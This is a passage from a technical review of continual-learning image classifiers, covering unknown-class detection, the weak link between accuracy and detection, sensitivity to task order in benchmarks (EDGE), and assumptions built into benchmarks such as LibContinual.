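Suppose the stored images of an old task have an average score of 6 and those of the newest task have an average of 18. An old-class image scores 6 for its own task and 2 for the new one, while an unknown image scores 1 for the old task and 7 for the new one. Plain energy wrongly ranks the unknown image as more familiar, by about 7 to 6. Recalibration adds the difference between the averages, 12, to the old task's scores, which raises the old-class image to 18 and the unknown image to 13.

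On CIFAR-10, this raised average AUROC from 61.2% to 69.3% for Dark Experience Replay and from 67.2% to 71.6% for BiC. For the other three learners, including iCaRL, the gain was one point or less. The large gain for Dark Experience Replay mostly made up for a weakness of the energy score, since plain maximum softmax probability already scored 69.0% with that learner. Softmax probabilities don't change when all the logits drop by the same amount, but they can change when the logits for old classes shift relative to those for new ones.

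Detectors that use distances have another problem, because unknown images can end up closer to known ones as the model learns more classes. ElAraby and colleagues found that the median distance in feature space from an unknown image to the nearest known image shrank by about 28% over the five CIFAR-10 tasks. The old classes' features had moved little, but new classes had filled the space around them. Adjusting each task's distance scores didn't help, because the gap between unknown and known images had narrowed.

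### What changes with a pretrained backbone?

OpenCIL and the main TOOD experiments use small networks trained from scratch. Learners with pretrained backbones generally detect unknown classes better. The table gives average AUROC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

| Work | Backbone | Unknown inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | ResNet-32, from scratch | Six outside datasets | 69–75 |
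| Gupta, Angioni and colleagues | DeiT-S/16, pretrained | Classes from later tasks | 79–81 |
| Momeni and colleagues | DINO, pretrained | Classes from later tasks | 86.9 |
| Momeni and colleagues | DINO, pretrained | Four outside datasets | 90.7 |

The last two rows come from *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2026). With the same method, classes from later tasks were harder to detect than classes from outside datasets. FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, did much to raise the average for outside datasets, with an AUROC of 96.8%. On CIFAR-10, a near dataset, AUROC was 88.2%. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that near classes remain much harder to detect than far ones for models that combine images and text.

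As with rare classes, the pretraining images may already include the classes that a test treats as unknown. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues used a backbone pretrained without the 389 ImageNet classes most similar to those in the CIFAR datasets, which may be one reason for their lower figures. Momeni and colleagues chose backbones pretrained without class labels, which prevents labels from leaking into the test but doesn't remove images of the unknown classes from the pretraining data.

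A good backbone isn't enough on its own. On Stanford Cars, a set of 196 car models, Momeni and colleagues first measured familiarity as similarity to the nearest class average in DINO's features. AUROC was 58.7%, not far above chance. Their method, AnaNC, then calculates a fixed transformation of the features, much as analytic learners calculate a classifier, so it needs no stored images. The transformation pulls all images of a class towards one target point. The targets $\tilde\mu_i$ have length 1 and lie at equal angles from one another:

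$$\tilde\mu_i\cdot\tilde\mu_j=-\frac{1}{C-1}\quad\text{for } i\ne j,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes so far. With four classes, they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Among all such arrangements, AnaNC uses the one closest to the original class averages, and it recalculates the targets when new classes arrive.

Pulling each class together around its own average raised AUROC on Stanford Cars to 69.5%. Spacing the targets equally as well raised it to 81.8%. On CIFAR-100, where the starting figure was 84.6%, the whole method added only 2.3 points. The arrangement of classes therefore matters most when they look alike. (Momeni and colleagues also report a measure called FPR95, but define it as the share of known inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of unknown ones, so those figures aren't comparable with OpenCIL's.)

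The choice of score can matter as much as the backbone, and a score that works well with one learner can fail with a very similar one. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues compared two learners that give each task its own small classifier. MORE uses stored images from other tasks to teach each classifier what to reject, while their own method, BUILD, trains each classifier only on its own task. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, both learners had an AUROC of between 79% and 80% with maximum softmax probability. With the energy score, BUILD stayed at 79.4% but MORE fell to 65.8%.

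Jia, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners* that standard classifiers on pretrained backbones give no usable signal for rejection. However, they compared the confidence of the right task's classifier with that of the wrong one only on classes that the whole system had learned. Results from Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, suggest that the signal is weak but real. With classes from the next task as unknowns, an ordinary linear classifier on a frozen, prompt-tuned backbone had a final AUROC of 77.4% on ten-task CUB-200 and 86.3% on ten-task ImageNet-R.

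Pretraining doesn't remove the bias against old classes either. Udayangani and colleagues took a learner near the end of a five-task ImageNet-R sequence and measured FPR95 separately for each task it had learned. It was clearly higher for the older tasks. The learner used a type of classifier meant to reduce forgetting, which passes each feature value $z$ through a row of bell-shaped functions,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-c_i)^2}{2(\alpha_t s)^2}\right),$$

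with centres $c_i$ spaced $s$ apart. Their remedy gives older tasks a smaller width factor $\alpha_t$, so that a slight difference between an old class and an unknown one causes a larger change in the response. They also multiply the maximum softmax probability by a measure of how closely the image matches any learned task.

Averaged over sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks on CUB-200, the full method had an AUROC of 84.4% and an FPR95 of 55.8%, compared with 78.8% and 68.7% for the linear classifier. On ten-task ImageNet-R, AUROC rose by less than a point, though FPR95 fell from 45.7% to 40.0%. Udayangani and colleagues attribute the larger improvement on CUB-200 to the small details that distinguish bird species, which narrow functions can pick up. They say each ImageNet-R class mixes several styles, which narrow functions can separate too sharply.

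Results for the same learner can vary widely between studies. CODA-Prompt, which was used for the linear-classifier results above, reached an AUROC of 86.3% on ten-task ImageNet-R in tests by Udayangani and colleagues, but only 60.5% in tests by Momeni and colleagues. Udayangani and colleagues measured AUROC at the end of the sequence and used only the next task's classes as unknowns. Momeni and colleagues averaged over all stages, used every later class as an unknown and scored familiarity by maximum logit. The pretraining may also differ, and neither study separates the effects of these differences.

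## Does a more accurate continual learner detect unknown classes better?

A continual learner can become more accurate while getting worse at detecting unknown classes. There is a good theoretical reason to expect the two abilities to improve together, because a class-incremental learner must work out that an image does not belong to most of its tasks, which is already a kind of detection. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a set of theorems, but later experiments show a much looser connection between accuracy and detection.

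### Choosing the task, then the class

Suppose a learner has studied cats and dogs in one task and cows and horses in another. To label a picture "horse", it must in effect choose the second task and then choose horse over cow. For an image $x$, a task $k$ and a class $j$ within that task,

$$P(k,j\mid x)=P(j\mid k,x)\,P(k\mid x).$$

Most learners don't make the two choices separately, but their class probabilities imply both. For example, adding the probabilities of cow and horse gives the probability of the second task.

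Kim and colleagues measure each choice by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Because the probabilities multiply, the losses add:

$$L_{\text{class}}=L_{\text{within}}+L_{\text{task}}.$$

If the right task gets a probability of 0.6 and the right class within it gets 0.9, the losses are 0.51 and 0.11, and the total is 0.62. A task-incremental test supplies the task, which removes the first loss and helps explain why scores in that setting are so much higher.

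Each task can have a detector that outputs a probability $d_k$ that the image belongs to task $k$. The probabilities used to choose the task can serve as these outputs. If the right task has a probability of 0.9, the other tasks share the remaining 0.1, so every detector gives the right yes-or-no answer a probability of at least 0.9. No detector's loss can therefore exceed the loss of the task choice.

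The link also works in reverse. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs produces task probabilities. If the detector for task $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$, and $r$ is the right task, then

$$L_{\text{task}}\le e^{\delta_r}\sum_k\left(1-e^{-\delta_k}\right).$$

The bound shrinks to zero as the detectors improve, but it grows with the number of tasks because the sum has a term for each one. If each detector always gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the bound guarantees the right task a probability of about 90% with ten tasks, but only 36% with a hundred.

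### Better detection between tasks improves accuracy

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and computed an AUROC for each, treating that task's test images as known and those of the other nine as unknown.

Kim and colleagues first added a detector called ODIN to nine trained learners. ODIN adjusts how sharply the softmax probabilities favour the top class, and alters each image slightly to raise that class's probability. AUROC and final accuracy rose or fell together for eight of the nine learners, although several of the changes were tiny. The exception was learning without forgetting, whose AUROC fell from 88.3% to 87.1% while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. Kim and colleagues explain that ODIN also corrected this learner's strong bias towards later tasks.

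A second experiment, in which Kim and colleagues combined CSI with two parameter-isolation methods, HAT and SupSup, produced much larger changes. CSI trains a network to treat rotated copies of its training images as unfamiliar. With CSI instead of ODIN, HAT's AUROC rose from 77.8% to 84.5% and its accuracy from 41.2% to 63.3%. SupSup's AUROC rose from 80.6% to 86.8% and its accuracy from 46.7% to 65.1%.

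CSI also raised HAT's accuracy when it was given each image's task, from 84.0% to 92.0%. This explains only a small part of the 22-point gain in accuracy without that information. Of the images HAT classified correctly when given the task, it originally classified 49% correctly without it, and CSI raised that share to 69%. Had the share stayed at 49%, accuracy without the task would have risen by only about 4 points.

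### Why the theorem doesn't cover unknown classes

Both experiments measured how well a learner tells its own tasks apart. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which extends the theory, calls this closed-world detection. Open-world detection means recognising that an image belongs to none of the learned tasks. Good open-world detection implies good closed-world detection, but not the other way round.

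For example, a detector for the cow-and-horse task could work perfectly on the four known animals by responding to hooves. A giraffe also has hooves, so the detector would accept it. An ordinary class-incremental test would not reveal this problem.

The extended theory adds an imaginary task that stands for everything unknown. Its probability is high only when every detector rejects the image:

$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\prod_k(1-d_k)}{\sum_k d_k+\prod_k(1-d_k)}.$$

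If two detectors each give an image a 10% chance of belonging to their task, the probability that it is unknown is 80%. If ten detectors each give it 10%, that probability falls to 26%. Under this formula, as tasks accumulate, the detectors must become more certain that the same image doesn't belong to their tasks in order to reject it.

Even for closed-world detection, the guarantee is weak at the accuracies that most learners reach. If a learner gives the right class a probability of 50%, the theorem guarantees only that there are detectors that give the right answer a probability of at least 50%, and that minimum is no better than a coin toss. The theorem also does not guarantee that a common score such as energy will work as well as those detectors.

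### Accuracy and detection across fifteen learners

The benchmark that Gupta and colleagues published in December 2025 tests open-world detection directly. They trained fifteen continual learners on CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 and 20 tasks and applied fourteen detectors to each after training. For six of the learners, they also tried three methods that change the training itself, making 462 combinations. Every learner used a ResNet-32, and those with a buffer stored 2,000 images. After each task, the classes of all later tasks served as unknowns.

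The table shows results for ten tasks, using maximum softmax probability as the familiarity score. The reference learner keeps all earlier data. ER-ACE is a replay method designed to limit sudden changes in the features of old classes.

| Learner | Average incremental accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, keeps all data | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| BiC | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 59.6 | 58.3 |
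| iCaRL | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 | 65.5 |
| Experience replay | 54.4 | 64.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 45.6 | 61.3 |

The reference learner leads in both accuracy and detection, and elastic weight consolidation, with an accuracy of only 25.6%, was also among the weaker learners at detection. So large differences in accuracy tend to come with differences in detection. Among the six continual learners in the table, however, the accuracy and detection rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.14. Learning without forgetting is 14 points less accurate than Dynamically Expandable Representation but has an AUROC 3 points higher. It also led in detection with 5 and 20 tasks.

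Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for strong detection. "Necessary" seems too strong, because MIR, a replay method with an accuracy of 45.2%, was among the most reliable learners for detection.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection, because accuracy depends on which logit is highest for each image, while AUROC depends on how the scores of known and unknown images compare. If a network multiplied all the logits of one image by ten, its prediction would stay the same, but the maximum softmax probability could rise to nearly 1. A learner can therefore classify known images accurately and still give unknown images higher scores than known ones.

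The simplest detectors were the most consistent. Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy worked best with most learners. More elaborate detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, usually did much worse.

### Stored feature statistics go out of date

Mahalanobis distance relies on stored class averages, which become outdated as the network changes. The benchmark calculates averages for new classes after each task but does not recalculate the old ones.

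Suppose later training shifts the features of cats by $\Delta$ without changing their spread. If there are $m$ features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, the expected squared distance from a cat to the stored cat average grows from $m$ to

$$m+\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta.$$

In a network with a single feature, cats might originally average 0 with a variance of 1. If the average moves to 3, a typical cat is at a squared distance of 9 from the stored average of 0. An unknown animal with a feature value of 1 is at a squared distance of 1, so it looks more familiar than the cat.

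Mahalanobis distance worked best with iCaRL, where it did 12% better than with the reference learner. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learners built around class averages may suit detectors that use distances. Alternatively, iCaRL's features may have moved less. It had the lowest forgetting of the fifteen learners, at 11.5 points with ten tasks. The reference learner forgot even less, but it had all the old data to keep its classifier matched to its changing features, so those features could move a long way without harming accuracy. Measuring how far the features moved in both networks would help to distinguish these explanations.

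### Training a learner to be less confident

The benchmark's three training methods change the network before any detector is applied, to make detection easier. Outlier Exposure adds 300,000 outside images and trains the network to assign them equal probability across all classes. LogitNorm rescales the logits during training, so the network can't lower its loss just by making them all larger. PixMix blends the training images with fractal patterns.

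The table gives the change in average incremental accuracy, then the change in AUROC, both in percentage points, for ten tasks. The detector is again maximum softmax probability.

| Learner | Outlier Exposure | LogitNorm | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | −0.3, +6.9 | +2.4, +3.7 | +2.1, +3.2 |
| ER-ACE | −6.5, +0.6 | 0.0, +0.6 | −2.1, +0.3 |
| BiC | −6.2, +7.4 | −24.3, +2.2 | +1.2, +3.3 |
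| iCaRL | −32.8, −7.6 | −16.5, −0.4 | +4.3, +3.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | −19.3, −2.0 | −3.1, −0.8 | +1.7, +3.0 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | +6.9, +2.5 | +0.1, +0.6 | +4.4, +1.6 |

PixMix is the safest choice here, since it improved detection for every learner and lowered accuracy only for ER-ACE. It also raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 5 to 10%. Outlier Exposure produced the largest gains in detection, but it clearly lowered accuracy with BiC and sharply lowered both detection and accuracy with iCaRL.

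The most accurate learner was not the best at detecting unknown classes. With Outlier Exposure, Dynamically Expandable Representation reached an accuracy of 66.5% but an AUROC of only 60.8%, while experience replay reached an accuracy of 54.1% and an AUROC of 71.7%.

### What changes when the unknowns are future classes?

Classes from later tasks are a natural test of detection, because a continual learner would ideally notice new classes before learning them. Their images share the style of the known ones, so skill at telling learned tasks apart should carry over to them more easily than to house numbers or textures. This makes the weak link between accuracy and detection more surprising.

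Tests that use future classes also can't be run after the last task, when no future classes remain and the oldest classes have had the most time to be forgotten. Outside datasets allow a test at that point too.

Gupta and colleagues criticise OpenCIL's equal numbers of known and unknown images as unrealistic, but their own ten-task test begins with nine unknown images for every known one. AUROC doesn't depend on this ratio, but it does depend on which classes are unknown, and these change at every stage.

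The reference learner faces the same changing mix of classes, but its AUROC barely changed, at 74.1% with 5 tasks, 74.5% with 10 and 74.4% with 20. Over the same three tests, iCaRL fell from 67.7% to 62.8% and then 56.1%, and Dynamically Expandable Representation fell from 63.9% to 58.3% and then 54.0%, close to chance. Most of that decline must therefore come from learning in sequence with little data from earlier tasks.

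### Detection without stored data

BUILD is one of some recent methods that keep no old images. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues compared it with the buffer-based MORE. BUILD adds a classifier for each task and small adapters to a frozen backbone, and it uses masks to protect the parts of the adapters that earlier tasks rely on. At test time, every task's classifier scores the image. BUILD predicts the class with the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is too low.

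BUILD therefore uses the same score to choose the task and to detect unknown classes, which makes it a direct test of whether the two abilities improve together. The table gives final accuracy and then AUROC on CIFAR-100, with classes from later tasks as the unknowns. MORE stores 2,000 images in these tests, and its row uses the score its designers chose.

| Learner and score | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
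|---|---|---|
| BUILD, maximum softmax probability | 62.9, 79.3 | 59.4, 78.2 |
| BUILD, softmax combined with Mahalanobis distance | 71.5, 79.5 | 66.9, 75.1 |
| BUILD, energy | 69.4, 79.4 | 62.9, 75.3 |
| BUILD, energy combined with Mahalanobis distance | 73.5, 81.0 | 69.0, 78.4 |
| MORE, softmax combined with Mahalanobis distance | 70.4, 81.1 | 69.9, 80.0 |

All four BUILD rows use the same training and differ only in the score. With twenty tasks, combining softmax with Mahalanobis distance raised accuracy by more than 7 points but lowered AUROC by about 3. The combined score was better at separating the learned tasks from one another (closed-world detection) but worse at separating them from unknown classes (open-world detection).

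Combining distance with energy improved both measures. Distances may work better here than in the larger benchmark because the masks keep each task's features nearly fixed, so the stored statistics stay valid. The pretrained backbone may also help. With this score, BUILD came close to MORE in detection while needing about half the memory and less than half the training time on CIFAR-100.

Udayangani and colleagues also work without stored data, using a frozen ViT-B/16 and learned prompts. Each task has a set of keys, learned feature vectors that represent its images. The system finds the key closest to a new image and uses that key's task to choose the width of the classifier's bell-shaped functions. It also multiplies the maximum softmax probability by the image's similarity to that key, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

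Their comparison of classifiers on CUB-200 shows another split between accuracy and detection. The figures are for twenty tasks.

| Classifier | Final accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.7 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Nearest class average | 81.4 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Bell-shaped functions, fixed width | 75.2 | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| Full method | 75.7 | 84.8 | 50.5 |

Assigning images to the nearest class average gave the highest accuracy, almost 20 points above the linear classifier, but the worst detection of unknown classes. The full method improved detection over fixed-width functions with almost no change in accuracy.

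The full method's advantage is less clear elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, its AUROC was 90.0%, compared with 89.3% for the linear classifier. On ImageNet-R with ten tasks, the linear classifier with entropy as the score had a higher AUROC than the full method (88.0% vs. 86.9%), although the full method had a lower FPR95.

A rejection threshold is also harder to choose without stored data. Udayangani and colleagues suggest setting it from the current task's images or from a small held-out set. But Miao and colleagues found that learners tend to be less confident about old classes than new ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of images from the newest task could therefore reject far more than 5% of images from older tasks. FPR95 doesn't reveal this problem because the experimenter sets its threshold using test images from all the known classes, which a system without old data would not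 have.

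## What do average scores conceal?

Like FPR95, accuracy scores can hide uneven failures, even when the images are clean, the classes are balanced and every test image belongs to a learned class. Researchers usually average these scores over all the classes and over a few random orders in which the classes arrived.

### Three orders out of ninety

Researchers typically train a class-incremental learner on three to five random class orders and report the mean and standard deviation. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, tested how much variation this misses. If $N$ classes are divided into $K$ tasks of $M$ classes each, the number of possible orders is

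$$|\Omega|=\frac{N!}{(M!)^K},$$

because the order within a task makes no difference. For Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, that is about $10^{92}$. For six classes in three tasks, it is only 90, few enough to test them all.

L2P, which trains prompts for a frozen pretrained network, had a final accuracy between 71.8% and 92.5% on six CIFAR-100 classes, depending on the order in which it learned them. With three random orders, it scored between 83.8% and 87.3%, which would suggest a spread of 3.5 points instead of almost 21. Lai and colleagues describe a gap of up to 20% in their main example, but some of their other results vary more. CODA-Prompt's accuracy ranged from 18.7% to 57.8% on six ImageNet-R classes.

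Testing only a few random orders can also make the method with the lower worst-case score look safer. Across three orders, the lowest score was 26.2% for elastic weight consolidation and 24.2% for Dynamically Expandable Representation. Across all 90 orders, the lowest scores were 12.5% and 16.8%, respectively.

Task order has little effect on some methods. The score of RanPAC, an analytic learner, varied by only 0.3 points across orderings of the CIFAR-100 classes. RanPAC adapts its pretrained network to the first task and then calculates the classifier from running sums, so the order of the later tasks barely matters.

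*Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) also reports that final accuracy depends strongly on task order, and that some methods vary much more than others. *Bi-CRCL* (2026) found that reversing the order of tasks on medical images clearly lowered the scores of several methods, including SimpleCIL. SimpleCIL's drop is surprising because it compares images with fixed class averages, so its final accuracy should be the same in any order. The drop may come from a score that averages accuracy over training stages, since task order determines which classes are tested in the early stages.

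### How many random orders are enough?

Lai and colleagues argue that random sampling would require about 20,000 orders for 100 classes in ten tasks. When the sample is a tiny fraction of all orders, their theorem asks for

$$L\ge\frac{\ln(2|\Omega|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error in the mean accuracy and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of a larger error. They set $\varepsilon=0.1$, or 10 percentage points, and $\delta=0.05$.

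This is far more than the mean requires. The number of possible orders, $|\Omega|$, enters through a union bound, a device for guaranteeing many statements at once, but there is only one mean to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of values between 0 and 1, requires only

$$L\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx184.4,$$

or 185 orders. (Even the theorem's own formula gives about 10,800. The larger figure comes from a rough approximation of $|\Omega|$.)

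In practice, far fewer orders may be enough, because accuracy rarely varies from 0 to 100%. If all the scores lie within 20 points of one another, Hoeffding's inequality requires only eight orders for the same margin. Lai and colleagues use a second theorem, which does account for the range, to conclude that about 50 orders are enough when the range is 10 points. But with that range, the score from any single order is already within 10 points of the mean.

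Three random orders usually miss the extremes, which is the stronger argument against relying on them. The chance that $L$ random orders include none from the worst share $p$ is about $(1-p)^L$, so three orders miss the worst 5% about 86% of the time. An experimenter would need 59 orders for a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%, and 299 for at least one of the worst 1%.

### Searching for easy and hard orders

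Lai and colleagues' EDGE protocol looks for the extremes directly. It also uses three orders, but only one is random, and it chooses the other two using only the class names.

1. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a list of numbers, and EDGE measures how similar each pair of names is.
2. For the hard order, EDGE groups similar classes into the same task, such as apples with pears, and arranges the tasks so that neighbouring ones differ as much as possible.
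3. For the easy order, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and puts similar tasks next to each other.

In the 90-order experiments, most methods were more accurate when neighbouring tasks were similar. This fits the reasoning that a learner has to change more, and so forgets more, when the next task is very different. The opposite result also seemed plausible, since a learner that trains on apples and pears together can practise telling them apart.

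The table shows the lowest and highest final accuracy on the six CIFAR-100 classes.

| Method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| CODA-Prompt | 64.7–87.0 | 76.8–81.8 | 73.0–84.2 |
| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |

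EDGE recovered nearly the whole range for L2P but only about half for CODA-Prompt. For elastic weight consolidation, it found the worst case exactly but missed the best case by 11 points. For Dynamically Expandable Representation, the three random orders came closer to the true worst case than EDGE did.

A full-size benchmark has too many possible orders to test them all, so Lai and colleagues compared EDGE's orders with 600 random ones by training L2P on CUB-200, the bird dataset. Only six random orders scored below EDGE's hard order (58.5%), and none scored above its easy order (72.3%). An experimenter would normally need hundreds of training runs to find orders that extreme.

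Order matters less on larger benchmarks than in the six-class results. On all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, EDGE's easy and hard orders differed by about 3 points or less for the six pretrained methods, and by up to 8 points for methods trained from scratch. With more classes in each task, some of the differences between orders probably cancel out. But the difference for L2P on CUB-200 shows that a large benchmark can still be sensitive to order.

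EDGE also depends on informative class names. For a set of skin-lesion images, the correlation between name similarity and image similarity was only 0.28. Replacing each diagnosis name with a short visual description written by a language model raised the correlation to 0.65.

### Can three chosen orders estimate the mean?

EDGE averages its three scores to estimate a method's typical accuracy. If the easy and hard orders score $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$, and the true mean is $\mu$, the average is expected to be

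$$\frac{a_{\min}+a_{\max}+\mu}{3}.$$

This equals $\mu$ only if the two extremes are equally far from it. Suppose accuracy ranges from 72% to 92% but most orders do well, so the true mean is 85%. EDGE's estimate would average 83%, because one unusually bad order counts for a third of the result. A single random order would give the right mean on average, but its accuracy would vary more between draws.

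Lai and colleagues assume the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, which would make the extremes about equally far from the mean. However, they tested this only after a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to whatever power makes them look most normal. For L2P on CIFAR-100, that power was almost 12, so the original scores must have had a long tail of bad results, as in the example.

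The standard deviation is more clearly biased upward. In the L2P experiment on CUB-200, EDGE's extremes of 58.5% and 72.3% imply a standard deviation of at least 5.6 points, whatever accuracy the random order gives. All 600 random orders scored between 57.6% and 72.3%. A sample that size from a normal distribution spans about six standard deviations, so the true standard deviation was probably no more than about 2.5 points. EDGE's low and high scores are useful estimates of the extremes but not typical results, so an experimenter could report them separately and estimate the mean from random orders.

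### Unequal losses between classes

A mean over classes can hide a severe loss of accuracy in one of them, as with the digit 3 in the patch experiment. Unequal losses also occur with clean data. In a study of memory consolidation, Liu and colleagues found that class accuracies varied widely at the end of training, including between classes learned in the same task.

Average accuracy can hide severe forgetting of a single class. In one example, a model starts with about 80% accuracy on both cats and dogs. After four more tasks, it scores 70% on cats but only 5% on dogs. The mean falls from 80% to 37.5%, as it would if both classes had lost 42.5 points, but the two outcomes would be very different for a user who needs the model to recognise dogs.

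The cat and dog figures are probably illustrative rather than measured. Liu and colleagues introduce them with "for example" and describe a sequence of five tasks, but their experiments use ten. Their evidence for unequal losses comes from plots of class accuracies, which differed less between classes with their own method, BrainCL, than with the methods they compared it with.

Some differences between classes would appear even without forgetting, because some classes are harder from the start. A fair comparison therefore measures forgetting separately for each class. Differences can also arise by chance. Liu and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test has 50 images per class. If a model had the same true accuracy of 40% on all 100 classes, its best and worst measured scores would typically differ by about 35 points. To show that a method treats classes unequally, researchers need to find a larger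 gap than that or see the same classes do badly in repeated runs.

### Three convenient assumptions

Other test conditions can make a method look better than it would perform in use. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-implemented about twenty methods in one software library and examined three common assumptions: that a learner can train repeatedly on each task's data, that researchers can compare accuracy without counting all the memory a method uses, and that each task contains related classes.

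In the single-pass test, the learner saw each task's images once, in batches of ten. On CIFAR-100, WA, a replay method trained from scratch, reached a final accuracy of 51.6% with repeated passes but 9.5% with a single pass. Methods with pretrained backbones lost much less accuracy. L2P fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, and RanPAC from 91.8% to 88.1%. These comparisons are approximate because other settings, such as buffer size, may also have differed between the tests.

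Li and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to learners not having enough training to fit the data. If so, the low scores are not due entirely to forgetting. They don't report a control that trains jointly on all the data in a single pass, which would show how much limited training alone lowers accuracy.

Average scores can conceal differences in how much memory methods use. Some methods store images, while others store features, earlier copies of the model or extra parameters. Li and colleagues converted all of these to megabytes. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB of extra memory to 91% with 100 MB. But 100 MB could hold roughly 32,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, almost two thirds of the training set. At that size, the test does little to measure how well a method learns without old data.

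More memory helped some pretrained methods very little. On TinyImageNet, RanPAC's accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.6% as its extra memory grew from 16 to 439 MB. These memory figures exclude the backbone. That makes sense when comparing methods that share one, but leaving it out favours pretrained methods in comparisons with small networks, because a ViT-B/16 alone takes up about 340 MB.

Li and colleagues combined five datasets: CIFAR-10, clothing pictures, house numbers, MNIST digits and notMNIST letters. In one version, each task contained the related classes of a single dataset. In the other, they divided all the classes among tasks at random. The table gives final accuracy.

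| Method | One dataset per task | Classes mixed at random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 | −29.1 |
| InfLoRA | 83.7 | 57.1 | −26.5 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 | −20.7 |
| ER-ACE | 85.9 | 82.7 | −3.2 |
| iCaRL | 81.2 | 81.8 | +0.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 39.8 | 54.9 | +15.1 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 | 76.8 | +23.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as RanPAC and DualPrompt rely on similarities between the classes in a task. But mixing the classes can also put the digits 3 and 8 in different tasks, so the learner never trains on them together. With one dataset per task, the learner trains on similar digits together, and an image's style is almost enough to identify its task.

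RanPAC adapts its network only to the first task, so its large drop is especially hard to attribute to how later tasks group their classes. The first task may have prepared the network poorly for the rest. The scoring may also have changed. With one dataset per task, each dataset contributes a fifth of the final score. Once the classes are mixed, a dataset with more test images may count for more. The standard test set of house numbers has about 26,000 images, compared with 10,000 for MNIST. Reporting accuracy for each dataset would show whether this weighting affects the result.

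The results also seem to conflict with EDGE, which groups similar classes to create a difficult order. However, the two experiments differ in what clues they give to an image's task. All the classes in an EDGE test come from one dataset, so an image's style doesn't help identify its task. Whether grouping similar classes helps or harms a learner therefore seems to depend on both the method and the data.

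### What counts as a task?

Benchmark descriptions often omit how similar the classes in a task are. In their review of fourteen benchmarks, Korte and colleagues note that the random split of CIFAR-100 does not specify this, and that two studies using it may have different sequences of tasks. Tasks also vary widely, from telling two handwritten digits apart to learning a whole dataset of written instructions. Only one of the fourteen benchmarks, Continual World, measures how much each task helps with every other, and the result depends on the learner used.

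The way researchers divide a stream of data into tasks can change the forgetting score even if the learner stays exactly the same. Take an invented learner that trains on four equal blocks of classes without using task boundaries:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 90 | | | |
| After B | 70 | 90 | | |
| After C | 60 | 70 | 90 | |
| After D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

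If each block is a task, the losses are 40, 30 and 20 points, so average forgetting is 30 points. If A and B form one task and C and D another, accuracy on the first task falls from 80% to 55%, so forgetting is 25 points. Final accuracy is 67.5% either way. The coarser division does not count the drop in accuracy on A that occurred while the learner trained on B.

When a method uses task boundaries, dividing the data differently can also change what it learns. At the end of each task, elastic weight consolidation estimates which parameters matter, and replay methods often update their buffers. Korte and colleagues cite an experiment by Jhajj and Lin in which forgetting was about 9.8 points higher when a knowledge graph was split by type of relation instead of at random.

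Korte and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which one network learned to imitate another that changed gradually. They divided the same change into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total amount of training data constant. With more tasks, the learner's final errors were larger on stages that differed from the last task and smaller on stages that resembled it.

### Why researchers still use simple tests

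Korte and colleagues describe simple benchmarks as cheap, reproducible and comparable across papers, and credit them with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting. When the images are clean and the classes are balanced, an experimenter can rule out poor image quality and class imbalance as explanations for a drop in accuracy. The patch experiment worked because its two sequences differed only by a mark on one digit.

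Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, acknowledge that the standard setup is reproducible, transparent and simple. They object that researchers test many methods only in that setup, which encourages them to design for it and assume that the results will hold elsewhere. This is a good reason to add other tests while keeping the simple ones.

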